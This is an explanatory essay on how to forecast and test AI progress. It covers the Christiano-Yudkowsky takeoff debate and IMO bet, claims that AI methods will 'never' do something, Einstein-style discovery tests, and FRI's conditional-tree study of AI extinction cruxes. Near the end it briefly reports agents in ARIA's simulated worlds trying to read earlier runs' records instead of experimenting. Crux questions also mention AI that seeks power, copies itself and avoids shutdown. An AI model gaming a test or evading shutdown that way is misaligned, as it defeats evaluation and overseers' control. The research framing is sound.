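| 6.5 times | 22% | 1.4 times | Fast |

The forecast switches from slow to fast takeoff when AI output grows about 3.2-fold a year. Christiano thought a fast takeoff was nearly as likely as a slow one because he believed that output was already growing more than threefold. AI company revenue in the AI Digest survey grew about 6.5-fold, but revenue isn't the same as output, and such growth is hard to sustain as the totals approach the trillions.

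He also listed several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the model predicts. The most important is that people and AI may produce more together than separately, so AI raises output well before it can replace anyone. He gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance that AI's ability to handle short tasks before long ones would by itself make this effect large enough for a clearly slow takeoff. AI research also needs computers and large experiments, which don't double when the number of researchers does. Investment, which has driven much of AI's growth, may level off before AI becomes transformative.

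There are two other reasons to expect a faster takeoff. First, companies might put most of their AI to work on AI research, a field that employs few people, so research could speed up once AI does the work of millions of people rather than billions. Second, adding AI systems brings little economic return today but should eventually bring at least as much as adding workers. If so, the value of AI will accelerate even if the technology improves at a constant rate.

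Christiano assigns most of his probability of a fast takeoff to cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and less than 10 per cent to the kind of leap Yudkowsky has in mind. A takeoff that counts as fast would therefore do little to settle their argument. In the model with fourfold growth, takeoff counts as fast even though the world economy has grown by 14 per cent a year for four years, whereas Yudkowsky pictures an economy that stays on trend until the end.

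### What the output figures can miss

Daniel Kokotajlo, the contact for the AI Impacts search and later the lead author of AI 2027, argues for watching the point of no return instead of economic growth. That is when people would lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would cause both faster growth and loss of control, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Speeding up the whole economy may require cheap AI and years of building factories. A single very capable system might be able to control a government from behind the scenes, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

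The doubling test could then mislead in either direction. If companies take years to deploy each new system, AI might improve gradually and alarm everyone, yet growth could still jump from 3 per cent to 300 per cent, which would count as a fast takeoff. Or a human-level AI might appear suddenly and outmanoeuvre its opponents while costing $10,000 per hour of thought. It would be too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so the takeoff would count as slow even though the decisive event was abrupt.

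Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Christiano replied that the leading countries had accelerated much earlier. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast for the time, and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supports him less than he had thought. He still expects the point of no return to come before growth accelerates, while Christiano expects the reverse because he thinks companies will be able to bring AI products into use within months, before much better versions exist.

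Defining "output" is also a problem, because statisticians compare it across years by adjusting for the price of a basket of goods. Suppose the basket costs $100 and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50 and the same income buys 2.0 times as much. A thousandfold difference in technology changes measured output by only 10 per cent. Statisticians do update the basket, but then measured output depends on how and when they update it.

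Christiano admits that takeoff will probably be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others, mainly because they value AI research differently. He would prefer to use the figures of "alien accountants" who look at Earth and work out the present value of everything on it, and he thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely by that measure. This may well be the right quantity, but no statistics office publishes it. A more practical indicator, which he calls probably the biggest question, is how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely. If revenue only reaches tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counts as slow depends on how one values speculative investment in AI.

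In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who built the successor to Cotra's model, measures takeoff by AI capability instead of economic output. He estimates the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do all of them. If AI that could do them all arrives by 2100, he gives about a 25 per cent chance that the gap is less than a year and 50 per cent that it is less than three. Delays in adoption don't affect this measure, but it is harder to check than GDP because someone has to judge when AI could do a fifth of the tasks.

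### A test that may resolve too late

Forecasters can call a takeoff fast only after output has doubled within a year, and by then it may be too late to prepare. They can call a takeoff slow earlier, but on the gradual path above they can do so only at the end of year 4, just as the one-year doubling begins. The forecast is most useful before it resolves, because it gives people a reason to expect warning signs such as a year of 10 per cent growth. Christiano thought such a year would very likely come before any catastrophe but might still come too late to help.

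The wait also affects public forecasts. Metaculus put Christiano's question to forecasters in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), and in April 2025 the question's 221 forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 57 per cent chance. Kiely (2020) added a date in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asking whether a four-year doubling will happen before 2050. Forecasters gave that a 43 per cent chance. A one-year doubling would nearly always produce a four-year one too, so the 43 per cent covers both fast and slow takeoffs.

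Together, the two figures imply that at least 14 of the 57 percentage points belong to futures in which output has not doubled over any four years by 2050. But the first question is scheduled to resolve that year, so unless someone extends it, it will have no answer in those futures. Some forecasters may instead have been estimating which doubling will come first if both happen.

### The search for a bet

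In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something they could bet on sooner. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying that events had surprised gradualists, without saying beforehand which events would do so. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's preconditions could be met in many ways that didn't imply his conclusion.

Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually, while Yudkowsky thought it might move in jumps. But Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere had adopted it within two. Income was also a poor measure of usefulness, because competition could keep prices low however good the product became, and slow adoption could make income rise gradually even after a sudden improvement.

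A bet on a year of 10 per cent world growth looked more promising, because Christiano thought such a year very likely and Yudkowsky thought it hard to achieve. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic. The larger difficulty was that Christiano could win as soon as the growth occurred, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended without such a year having occurred. A win for Christiano would not have refuted Yudkowsky, who said that his model didn't forbid such growth, although it would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

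Christiano later offered a more detailed version in a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25 per cent chance to four consecutive years of over 10 per cent real growth before 2045, provided that both men felt automation was the cause. Yudkowsky would win if, for instance, growth rose from below 10 per cent in one year to 50 per cent in the next. He could then win before the end, though perhaps only shortly before, and Christiano called the conditions unsatisfying and somewhat arbitrary. Four years of growth at just over 10 per cent would raise output by only about 46 per cent, which is short of a doubling.

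Christiano came away thinking that the real disagreement was over whether AI has a "core of generality" that changes everything once someone finds it. He considered that idea "bonkers" and would have loved to bet against it. But Yudkowsky's theory is compatible with almost any ordinary trend until someone finds the core, so they had very little to bet on.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a dated question about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8 per cent chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would win gold under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16. Christiano separately gave a 4 per cent chance that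 an AI would solve the hardest problem.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, measured in bits, instead of money. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving twice the rival's probability to what happens. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, from a gold medal. Without one, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that a gold medal should double the weight people give to Yudkowsky's views relative to his own. A reader objected that this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

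The bet's deadline was unclear, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025" and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. Christiano would have put the probability at 10 per cent instead of 8 if developers had been allowed until the end of the year. Before the 2025 contest, he explained how he would judge the bet on the page of Manifold's prediction market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would require complete solutions within four and a half hours for each day's problems, from a system that its developers had fixed beforehand, and they could not make a hundred attempts and report the best.

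In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold. Neither solved the sixth problem. The contest's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists to grade its proofs. According to a comment on the bet, Christiano confirmed the result and the market resolved to yes.

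Yudkowsky won his bit, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Their Brier scores on this question are 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50 per cent forecast would have scored. Christiano had first given a gold medal an even lower probability, and he raised it within days, after looking at old problems and medal thresholds but before seeing any new AI results. So the bet partly tested how well each man judged the difficulty of Olympiad problems.

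In 2022 Christiano said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than smooth growth in model size. If he thought gold had an 8 per cent chance, then to be consistent he should have lowered that probability only to about 28 per cent if there was no gold. But he warned that the bet had little bearing on the deeper dispute. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic value, and there was hardly any existing trend for a sudden result to break. His theory predicts smooth progress where many companies compete for large profits, so a surprise in a neglected field doesn't contradict it.

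The medals may not even have revealed much about AI's abilities. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* found that the five solved problems were all easier than the hardest one AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system, had solved, and that the sixth was much harder. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* takes the result more seriously, because the companies used general language models without tools instead of specialised provers. That is some evidence that ability in one field carries over to others, but it doesn't show whether the world economy will take four years or one to double.

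## Claims that a method will never do something

Critics of an AI method often claim that no system of kind K will ever do task T. Like Popper's scientific laws, such a claim can be refuted by a single exception but never confirmed, however long we wait. By contrast, Yudkowsky's theory allowed almost any ordinary trend, which is why he and Christiano struggled to find a bet.

Armstrong and colleagues give two examples of "never" claims, one much better supported than the other. The law of conservation of energy implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. A Boeing engineer reportedly said of the 247, an airliner that held ten people, that there would never be a bigger plane. Neither claim had a counterexample when people first made it, but physicists had tested conservation of energy in many other settings, while no comparable evidence ruled out larger aircraft. The strength of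 a "never" claim therefore depends mostly on the mechanism behind it, at least until a counterexample turns up.

### Dreyfus on symbolic AI

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 RAND Corporation paper, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He mainly criticized symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules as symbols and the computer reasons by applying the rules.

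Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly notice what matters in a situation without going through the alternatives, recognise objects by processes they are unaware of, and use context to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. A programmer who tries to put the context into rules needs more rules for when each one applies, and those depend on context too. If Dreyfus was right, writing more rules would not solve the problem.

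Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that decent chess programs were still a long way off, and that computers would be unable to handle the ambiguity of human language. He also described a cycle in AI research, in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient" and note that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons, although he had no background in computing. The experts did worse. For example, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, had thought that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer.

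Dreyfus went wrong by extending his argument from programs with hand-written rules to every program a digital computer can run. He suggested that computers might be near their limit, that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about machines that weren't digital. His narrower claim about hand-written rules held up much better.

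| Kind of system (K) | Beating the best human chess player | Coping with ambiguous everyday language |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with hand-written rules | Refuted in 1997 | Not refuted |
| Any program on a digital computer | Refuted in 1997 | Refuted by language models |

IBM's Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules written mostly by people. Dreyfus was right that such a program would not play the way people do, but it still won. Language models run on digital computers, but they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Dreyfus hadn't foreseen that researchers would find new methods for the problems he described.

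Hubert Dreyfus later denied claiming that AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues don't accept this, because his 1965 paper, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", strongly suggests that progress had a limit. The paper would have settled the matter if it had stated precisely which methods could never do which tasks.

### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar claim about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and the speaker's intent. The intent usually concerns something outside language, and the training text contains only the expressions.

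Bender and Koller illustrated this with two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually replies in place of one of the islanders. Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that Bender and Koller accepted that the octopus might fool the other islander for a while, but held that more complicated requests would necessarily expose it, a prediction that could turn out to be false.

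Bender and Koller's paper included two sample tasks. In one, an islander with a few sticks is being chased by a bear and asks how to defend herself. In the other, the system has to complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, failed at both, and Bender and Koller argued that even the sum was beyond any pure language model.

OpenAI had already described GPT-3 when the paper was presented. Given a few examples, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. Chat models now give sensible advice about bears too. If T means doing these tasks, the claim was false within weeks.

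If T means learning meaning, defenders of the claim can cite Bender and Koller, who had already written that when the octopus's replies seem to make sense, the islander gives them their meaning. Bender made the same point about real models in 2021, after GPT-3, in the paper that called them "stochastic parrots". *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, a defence apparently written by a language model, adds that people can learn new words from other words only if they have already connected a minimal set of words to things in the world, which a model trained on words alone has not done.

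*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that critics use "meaning" and "understanding" too loosely, though it agrees that no language model will understand instructions in the sense of carrying them out in the world by itself. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) tries to turn Bender and Koller's octopus story into a proper test and finds severe drawbacks like those of the Turing test. One gap is that the story sets no conditions on the two islanders, even though a suspicious islander would be harder to fool.

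Other researchers have looked inside the models for the missing connection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a language model trained on raw text and a separate model trained on images represent things so similarly that a linear transformation can closely align their representations. It concludes that text contains some implicit information about the world. A defender of the octopus argument could reply that fitting the transformation usually requires some matched words and images, which already connect a minimal set of words to the world. Even so, the senses would have to supply much less than the octopus story suggests.

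The claim can also be so strong that no behaviour counts against it. In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument (1980), a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions so well that his replies pass for a Chinese speaker's. Searle concluded that a computer could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Armstrong and colleagues derive a testable prediction from the intuition behind this argument. If one team tries to pass the Turing test with ordinary programming and another uses brain-like components, the second is more likely to succeed, all else being equal. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Ordinary computers have since produced GPT-4.5's results in San Diego, but hardly anyone funded the brain-like approach, so the two did not compete on equal terms. People could also disagree about whether an artificial neural network counts as brain-like.

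### LeCun's moving table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler example in a podcast interview in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, could answer the question and explain that the object would move with the table. It ran on GPT-3.5, a model trained on text and code. Most of its training text was older than the interview, so it is unlikely to have copied the answer from there. Even if LeCun was right that nobody had written the rule down, stories about spilled drinks, train journeys and earthquakes depend on it, so learning it helps a model predict the next word in them.

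In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun kept the mechanism but dropped the example. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, fifty times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train a large model, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. He inferred that people learn most of what they know from observing the world.

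Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports instead that a small child has seen only about as much raw information as the largest models have read. If so, the argument has to depend on the type of data rather than the amount. That is reasonable, since video shows how things move, but it makes the fifty-fold gap irrelevant. Bytes are a poor measure anyway, because successive moments of vision, unlike successive sentences, are nearly identical.

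According to Gamble, LeCun says language models look smarter because they become more familiar with the kinds of questions people ask, though he makes exceptions for coding and mathematics. He also says that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI. This claim may never be tested, because leading developers now also train their models on images and by trial and error. Nobody can produce a counterexample to such a claim if nobody uses the method any more.

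### Two ways out of a counterexample

People who have made a "never" claim can respond to an apparent counterexample by denying that the system belongs to K, perhaps because it used a calculator, had seen images, or had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They can also deny that it really did T, as Bender and Koller's defenders do. According to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*, LeCun told the Financial Times that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". This wording allows the second response, because a critic who is shown a model that reasons well can always call the definition unreasonable.

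These replies are examples of the Duhem-Quine problem, and they are sometimes correct. If a model sends a sum to a calculator, its answer is not evidence of whether language models can add. But critics usually decide what counts after seeing the result. They could instead publish a claim beforehand, such as "No model trained only on text will correctly answer 95 out of 100 questions about moving objects," although even that claim leaves several gaps.

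| What the wording leaves open | Possible excuse | Added wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | It ran a physics simulation | "without tools or internet access" |
| Later training | Reinforcement learning made it a different kind of system | "including models given further training on text problems" |
| The questions | It had memorised them | "written after training ended and kept private" |
| Reliability | It was lucky | "in each of five runs" |
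| The standard | The questions were too easy or badly written | "which a panel of adults also answers at least 95 per cent correctly" |

A developer's training records can show whether a model belongs to K, and the model's score shows whether it passes T. If a model in K passes, the critic who made the claim has to admit that the prediction failed, but can still believe that the model understands nothing. Critics who don't want to risk a failed prediction can say beforehand that their claim isn't about behaviour, so that nobody mistakes it for a forecast.

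A single correct answer is often weak evidence, so the number of questions matters. An object on a moving table either moves with it or doesn't, so a model that guesses at random will be right half the time. Its chance of getting all ten of ten such questions right is 1 in 1,024. The questions also need to vary, for instance by covering both a gentle push, which carries the object along, and a sharp jerk, which can leave it behind.

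Whether a claim that models cannot do something is true can depend on how reliably they must do it. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of simple everyday questions. The best models solve nearly every family of questions at least once, but none of the 18 tested got through all the repetitions and variants without a mistake. The claim that no model can answer these questions is therefore false for nearly every family, unless it means answering them every time, which no model could yet do in November 2026.

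### Passing a test without the ability

A system may also pass a precise test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but not the law of gravity. In effect, it had a different wrong law for each system. Someone who had tested only its orbit predictions might have concluded that it understood gravity.

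The remedy is to test what the ability should make possible in new situations. A model that has learned the law of gravity should be able to apply it to a planetary system unlike any in its training, and one that has learned why objects on a table move with it should also be able to predict what happens to a cup on a moving tray. A critic can include these tasks in the definition of T from the start. Adding them only after a model has passed the original test again lets the critic avoid counting the claim as wrong, though it may lead to a better test next time.

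### Relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has taken the opposite approach by naming something a system would have to do to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then seeing whether it could come up with general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI.

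The logic is the reverse of a "never" claim, because a success would be conclusive but a failure would not. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), from Hassabis's own company, makes the matching "never" claim. It argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of the leap that produced them. Zahavy's reasons are that Einstein had too little data to find his theory by generalising from observations, and that deduction can't produce a theory's starting assumptions because it begins with them. He thinks AI would need a physically consistent model of the world, learned from more than text. He would be wrong if a model trained only on text from before 1912 produced the theory.

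The cut-off year determines how much the system has to discover for itself. A system trained on the physics of 1911 would start with special relativity and the equivalence principle (the idea that someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration), because Einstein had already published both. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses a version of the test with a cut-off of 1901 and special relativity as the goal. The article predicts that AI will fail however much computing power it has, because it would look for an answer within the old physics instead of giving up absolute time.

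"Derive general relativity" also needs a definition. Judges who know the theory may read it into vague remarks, so asking for a number would be safer. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. The finished theory gives about twice as much because it also accounts for the curvature of space. A system that produced equations giving the larger value without hints could not have found that value in the physics of 1911. The orbit of Mercury would be a weaker check, since astronomers already knew how far it strayed from Newton's prediction.

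Early attempts have run into practical problems. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. 张 reports that Hla gave it experimental findings and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. When told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and seemed to imitate the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

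This failure is weak evidence about what larger models could do. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that the model had 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training took around 4 × 10^20 operations, about 1/700 as many as GPT-3. Researchers could afford to train a much larger model, but they would have to find enough old text.

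Testers would also have to keep newer knowledge out of the training text. Zhang reports that Nick Levine and his colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Archives contain wrong dates, and mistakes in digitising them can mix in later material. For the 1911 test, one misdated article about the eclipse observations of 1919 could give away the result. Anyone who wanted to dispute a success would look for such an article first, so the training text would have to be open to inspection.

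*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which an AI system has to rediscover several known scientific breakthroughs independently. Using several makes it harder to pass because of a single leak or a lucky guess. Another way to avoid leaks is to invent the science. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has tested AI agents in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they have to discover. No old text can contain the answers, but in early runs some agents tried to look through the records of previous attempts instead of experimenting. ARIA also runs each model three times in each world and counts its best result. A model that finds the rules in 30 per cent of runs would find them at least once in three runs about 66 per cent of the time. One success is enough to refute a claim that the model could never find the rules, but it doesn't show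 that the model can find them reliably.

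## Conditional trees: asking experts what would change their minds

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at length without finding a near-term event that would settle much of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to make such searches systematic. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts which events would most change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They were looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question.

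### From an interview to a question

The team interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which was the "ultimate question", or U. The interviewer then asked which event, at least 10 per cent likely to happen by about 2030, would raise this probability the most. Interviewees chose their best idea, gave their probability of U if it happened, and usually repeated the exercise for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The result was a conditional tree, a branching diagram that leads from nearer events to U.

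Most of the answers were too vague to resolve. One expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI shuts many people out of some important administrative matter, does significant harm and meets a feeble response. FRI's writers turned this into a question labelled CX30, which resolves positively if any of the following happens by 2030:

- **Money.** In one country and year, AI systems keep at least 1 per cent of the population from all or a significant part of their money for a year or more, or keep domestic account holders from assets worth at least 0.5 per cent of GDP.
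- **Voting.** In a liberal democracy, AI systems stop at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, either by keeping them from voting or by discarding their votes.
- **Movement.** AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3 per cent of a country's residents for at least three months, through travel bans or the loss of documents such as passports.
- **Internet.** AI systems restrict access to the internet, or to parts of it that were legal at the time, for more than 10 per cent of a country's population for at least three months.
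- **Housing and work.** AI systems legally restrict more than 5 per cent of a country's citizens from certain types or areas of housing or employment for at least a year.

People can check these thresholds, but they leave out the harm and feeble response that the expert described. For comparison, the writers noted that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime. If fraud-detection software froze that many people's savings for a year, it would affect more than 1 per cent of the British population, and CX30 would resolve positively even if the banks had full control of the software.

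The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each one. The team chose a shortlist using these forecasts and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. In the end they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

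### The value of information

For each crux C, the forecasters gave P(C), the probability that it would happen, and P(U|C), their probability of U if it did. They had already given P(U), so their probability of U if C did not happen follows from

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

The survey flagged answers that broke this rule. Someone who puts U at 1 per cent cannot also give C a 20 per cent chance and U a 10 per cent chance if C happens, because those two figures imply that U is at least 2 per cent likely.

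The value of information measures how much a person expects to learn about U from finding out whether C happened. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The unit is the bit, as in the Olympiad bet. D is the number of bits by which someone who now believes p expects to outscore their earlier self, who believed q. The value of information averages this over the two possible answers:

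VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Suppose C has a probability of 0.4, and U has a probability of 0.75 if C happens and 0.5 if it doesn't. Then P(U) is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

- If C happens, the gain is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.4) = 0.072 bits.
- If C does not happen, the gain is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) = 0.029 bits.
- The value of information is 0.4 × 0.072 + 0.6 × 0.029, or about 0.046 bits.

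This figure is hard to compare between people, because someone who is nearly certain about U has little left to learn. A person who puts U at one in a million can expect at most a one in a thousand chance of ever raising it to 0.1 per cent. McCaslin's team therefore divides the value of information by its maximum, which is what the person would gain from an oracle that revealed whether U will happen. This maximum is the entropy of U:

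H(U) = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log₂(1 − P(U))

For a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.971 bits, so C provides 0.046 / 0.971, or 4.8 per cent of the maximum. In other words, the person expects the answer to remove 4.8 per cent of their uncertainty about U. (FRI's own figures use base-10 logarithms, which turn 0.046 into 0.014 but leave the percentage unchanged.)

Both measures depend entirely on a person's own probabilities. If those are badly wrong, a useless question can get a high score.

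### Which questions scored well

The table shows the superforecasters' average scores for the best five questions from the interviews and the best three from the forecasting sites.

| Question | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and experts judge the response ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work (CX30) | Interviews | 3.55% |
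| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts consider extinction-level pathogens possible and affordable | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Sites | 0.28% |
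| An AI passes a strict Turing test before 2030 | Sites | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Sites | 0.23% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews averaged about 1.2 per cent of the maximum, nine times as much as the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Popular questions are often about events people find interesting in themselves. People may enjoy forecasting whether a language model will beat a strong chess player, but the superforecasters expected to learn practically nothing about extinction from the site's question on language models and chess.

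The scores of single questions are much less reliable than the overall comparison, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster gave CX30 a 0.5 per cent chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. For this person the question had 25 per cent of the maximum value. For the other seven its value averaged about 0.5 per cent, and three of them would not change their minds at all. Removing this answer would lower the average for the 2030 interview questions to about 0.8 per cent, still around six times the average for the popular ones. The team kept such answers because one extreme view among eight people might represent a real faction in a larger group. That is reasonable, but eight people are too few to show how large the faction is.

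The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The team had chosen most of them because they did well in the quick round, which included the same eight superforecasters, but it chose the site questions mainly for their popularity. Two other interview questions, picked at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half, scored 0.02 and 0.26 per cent, no better than the best site questions. Some of the ninefold advantage may therefore come from the filtering. A fairer test would filter hundreds of site questions in the same way.

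### Experts valued different questions

The team also surveyed 11 experts, who put the average risk of extinction at 17 per cent, against 0.25 per cent for the superforecasters. Each expert rated only a few questions, so each question got four to six answers. CX30 came first among the 2030 questions for both groups. Experts found the questions for 2050 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those for 2030, and this difference remained when any one question or person was left out. If this pattern holds more widely, the experts most worried about AI expect to learn fairly little from the questions that will resolve soonest.

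Their top question, at 14.7 per cent of the maximum, was whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. An aligned AGI is a generally capable system that also passes tests of whether it does what people want. If there were still none by then, experts would become more worried, but superforecasters would on average become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

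The shortlist may have missed better questions for experts. FRI colleagues who knew the experts' views well had ranked the questions on their behalf, but knowing someone's opinion about AI risk is apparently not enough to predict what would change it. For 2030, the colleagues' rankings correlated negatively with the experts' own ratings. The experts rated second a question about AI buying goods for companies, which had been chosen at random from the bottom half.

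### Eight weeks of argument

An earlier FRI project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, used the same measure to study why people disagree. The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eight superforecasters who later rated the conditional trees had all taken part, so the two studies are not independent.

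For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate did not cause all of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments.

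The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the team collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Even an answer to this question would settle little of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

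| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic gave the finding a 15 per cent chance and the concerned participant 31.5 per cent, which the researchers combined into 22 per cent. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly 5 per cent smaller than before. A positive finding would widen the gap between this pair, while finding nothing would narrow it because the concerned participant would worry less.

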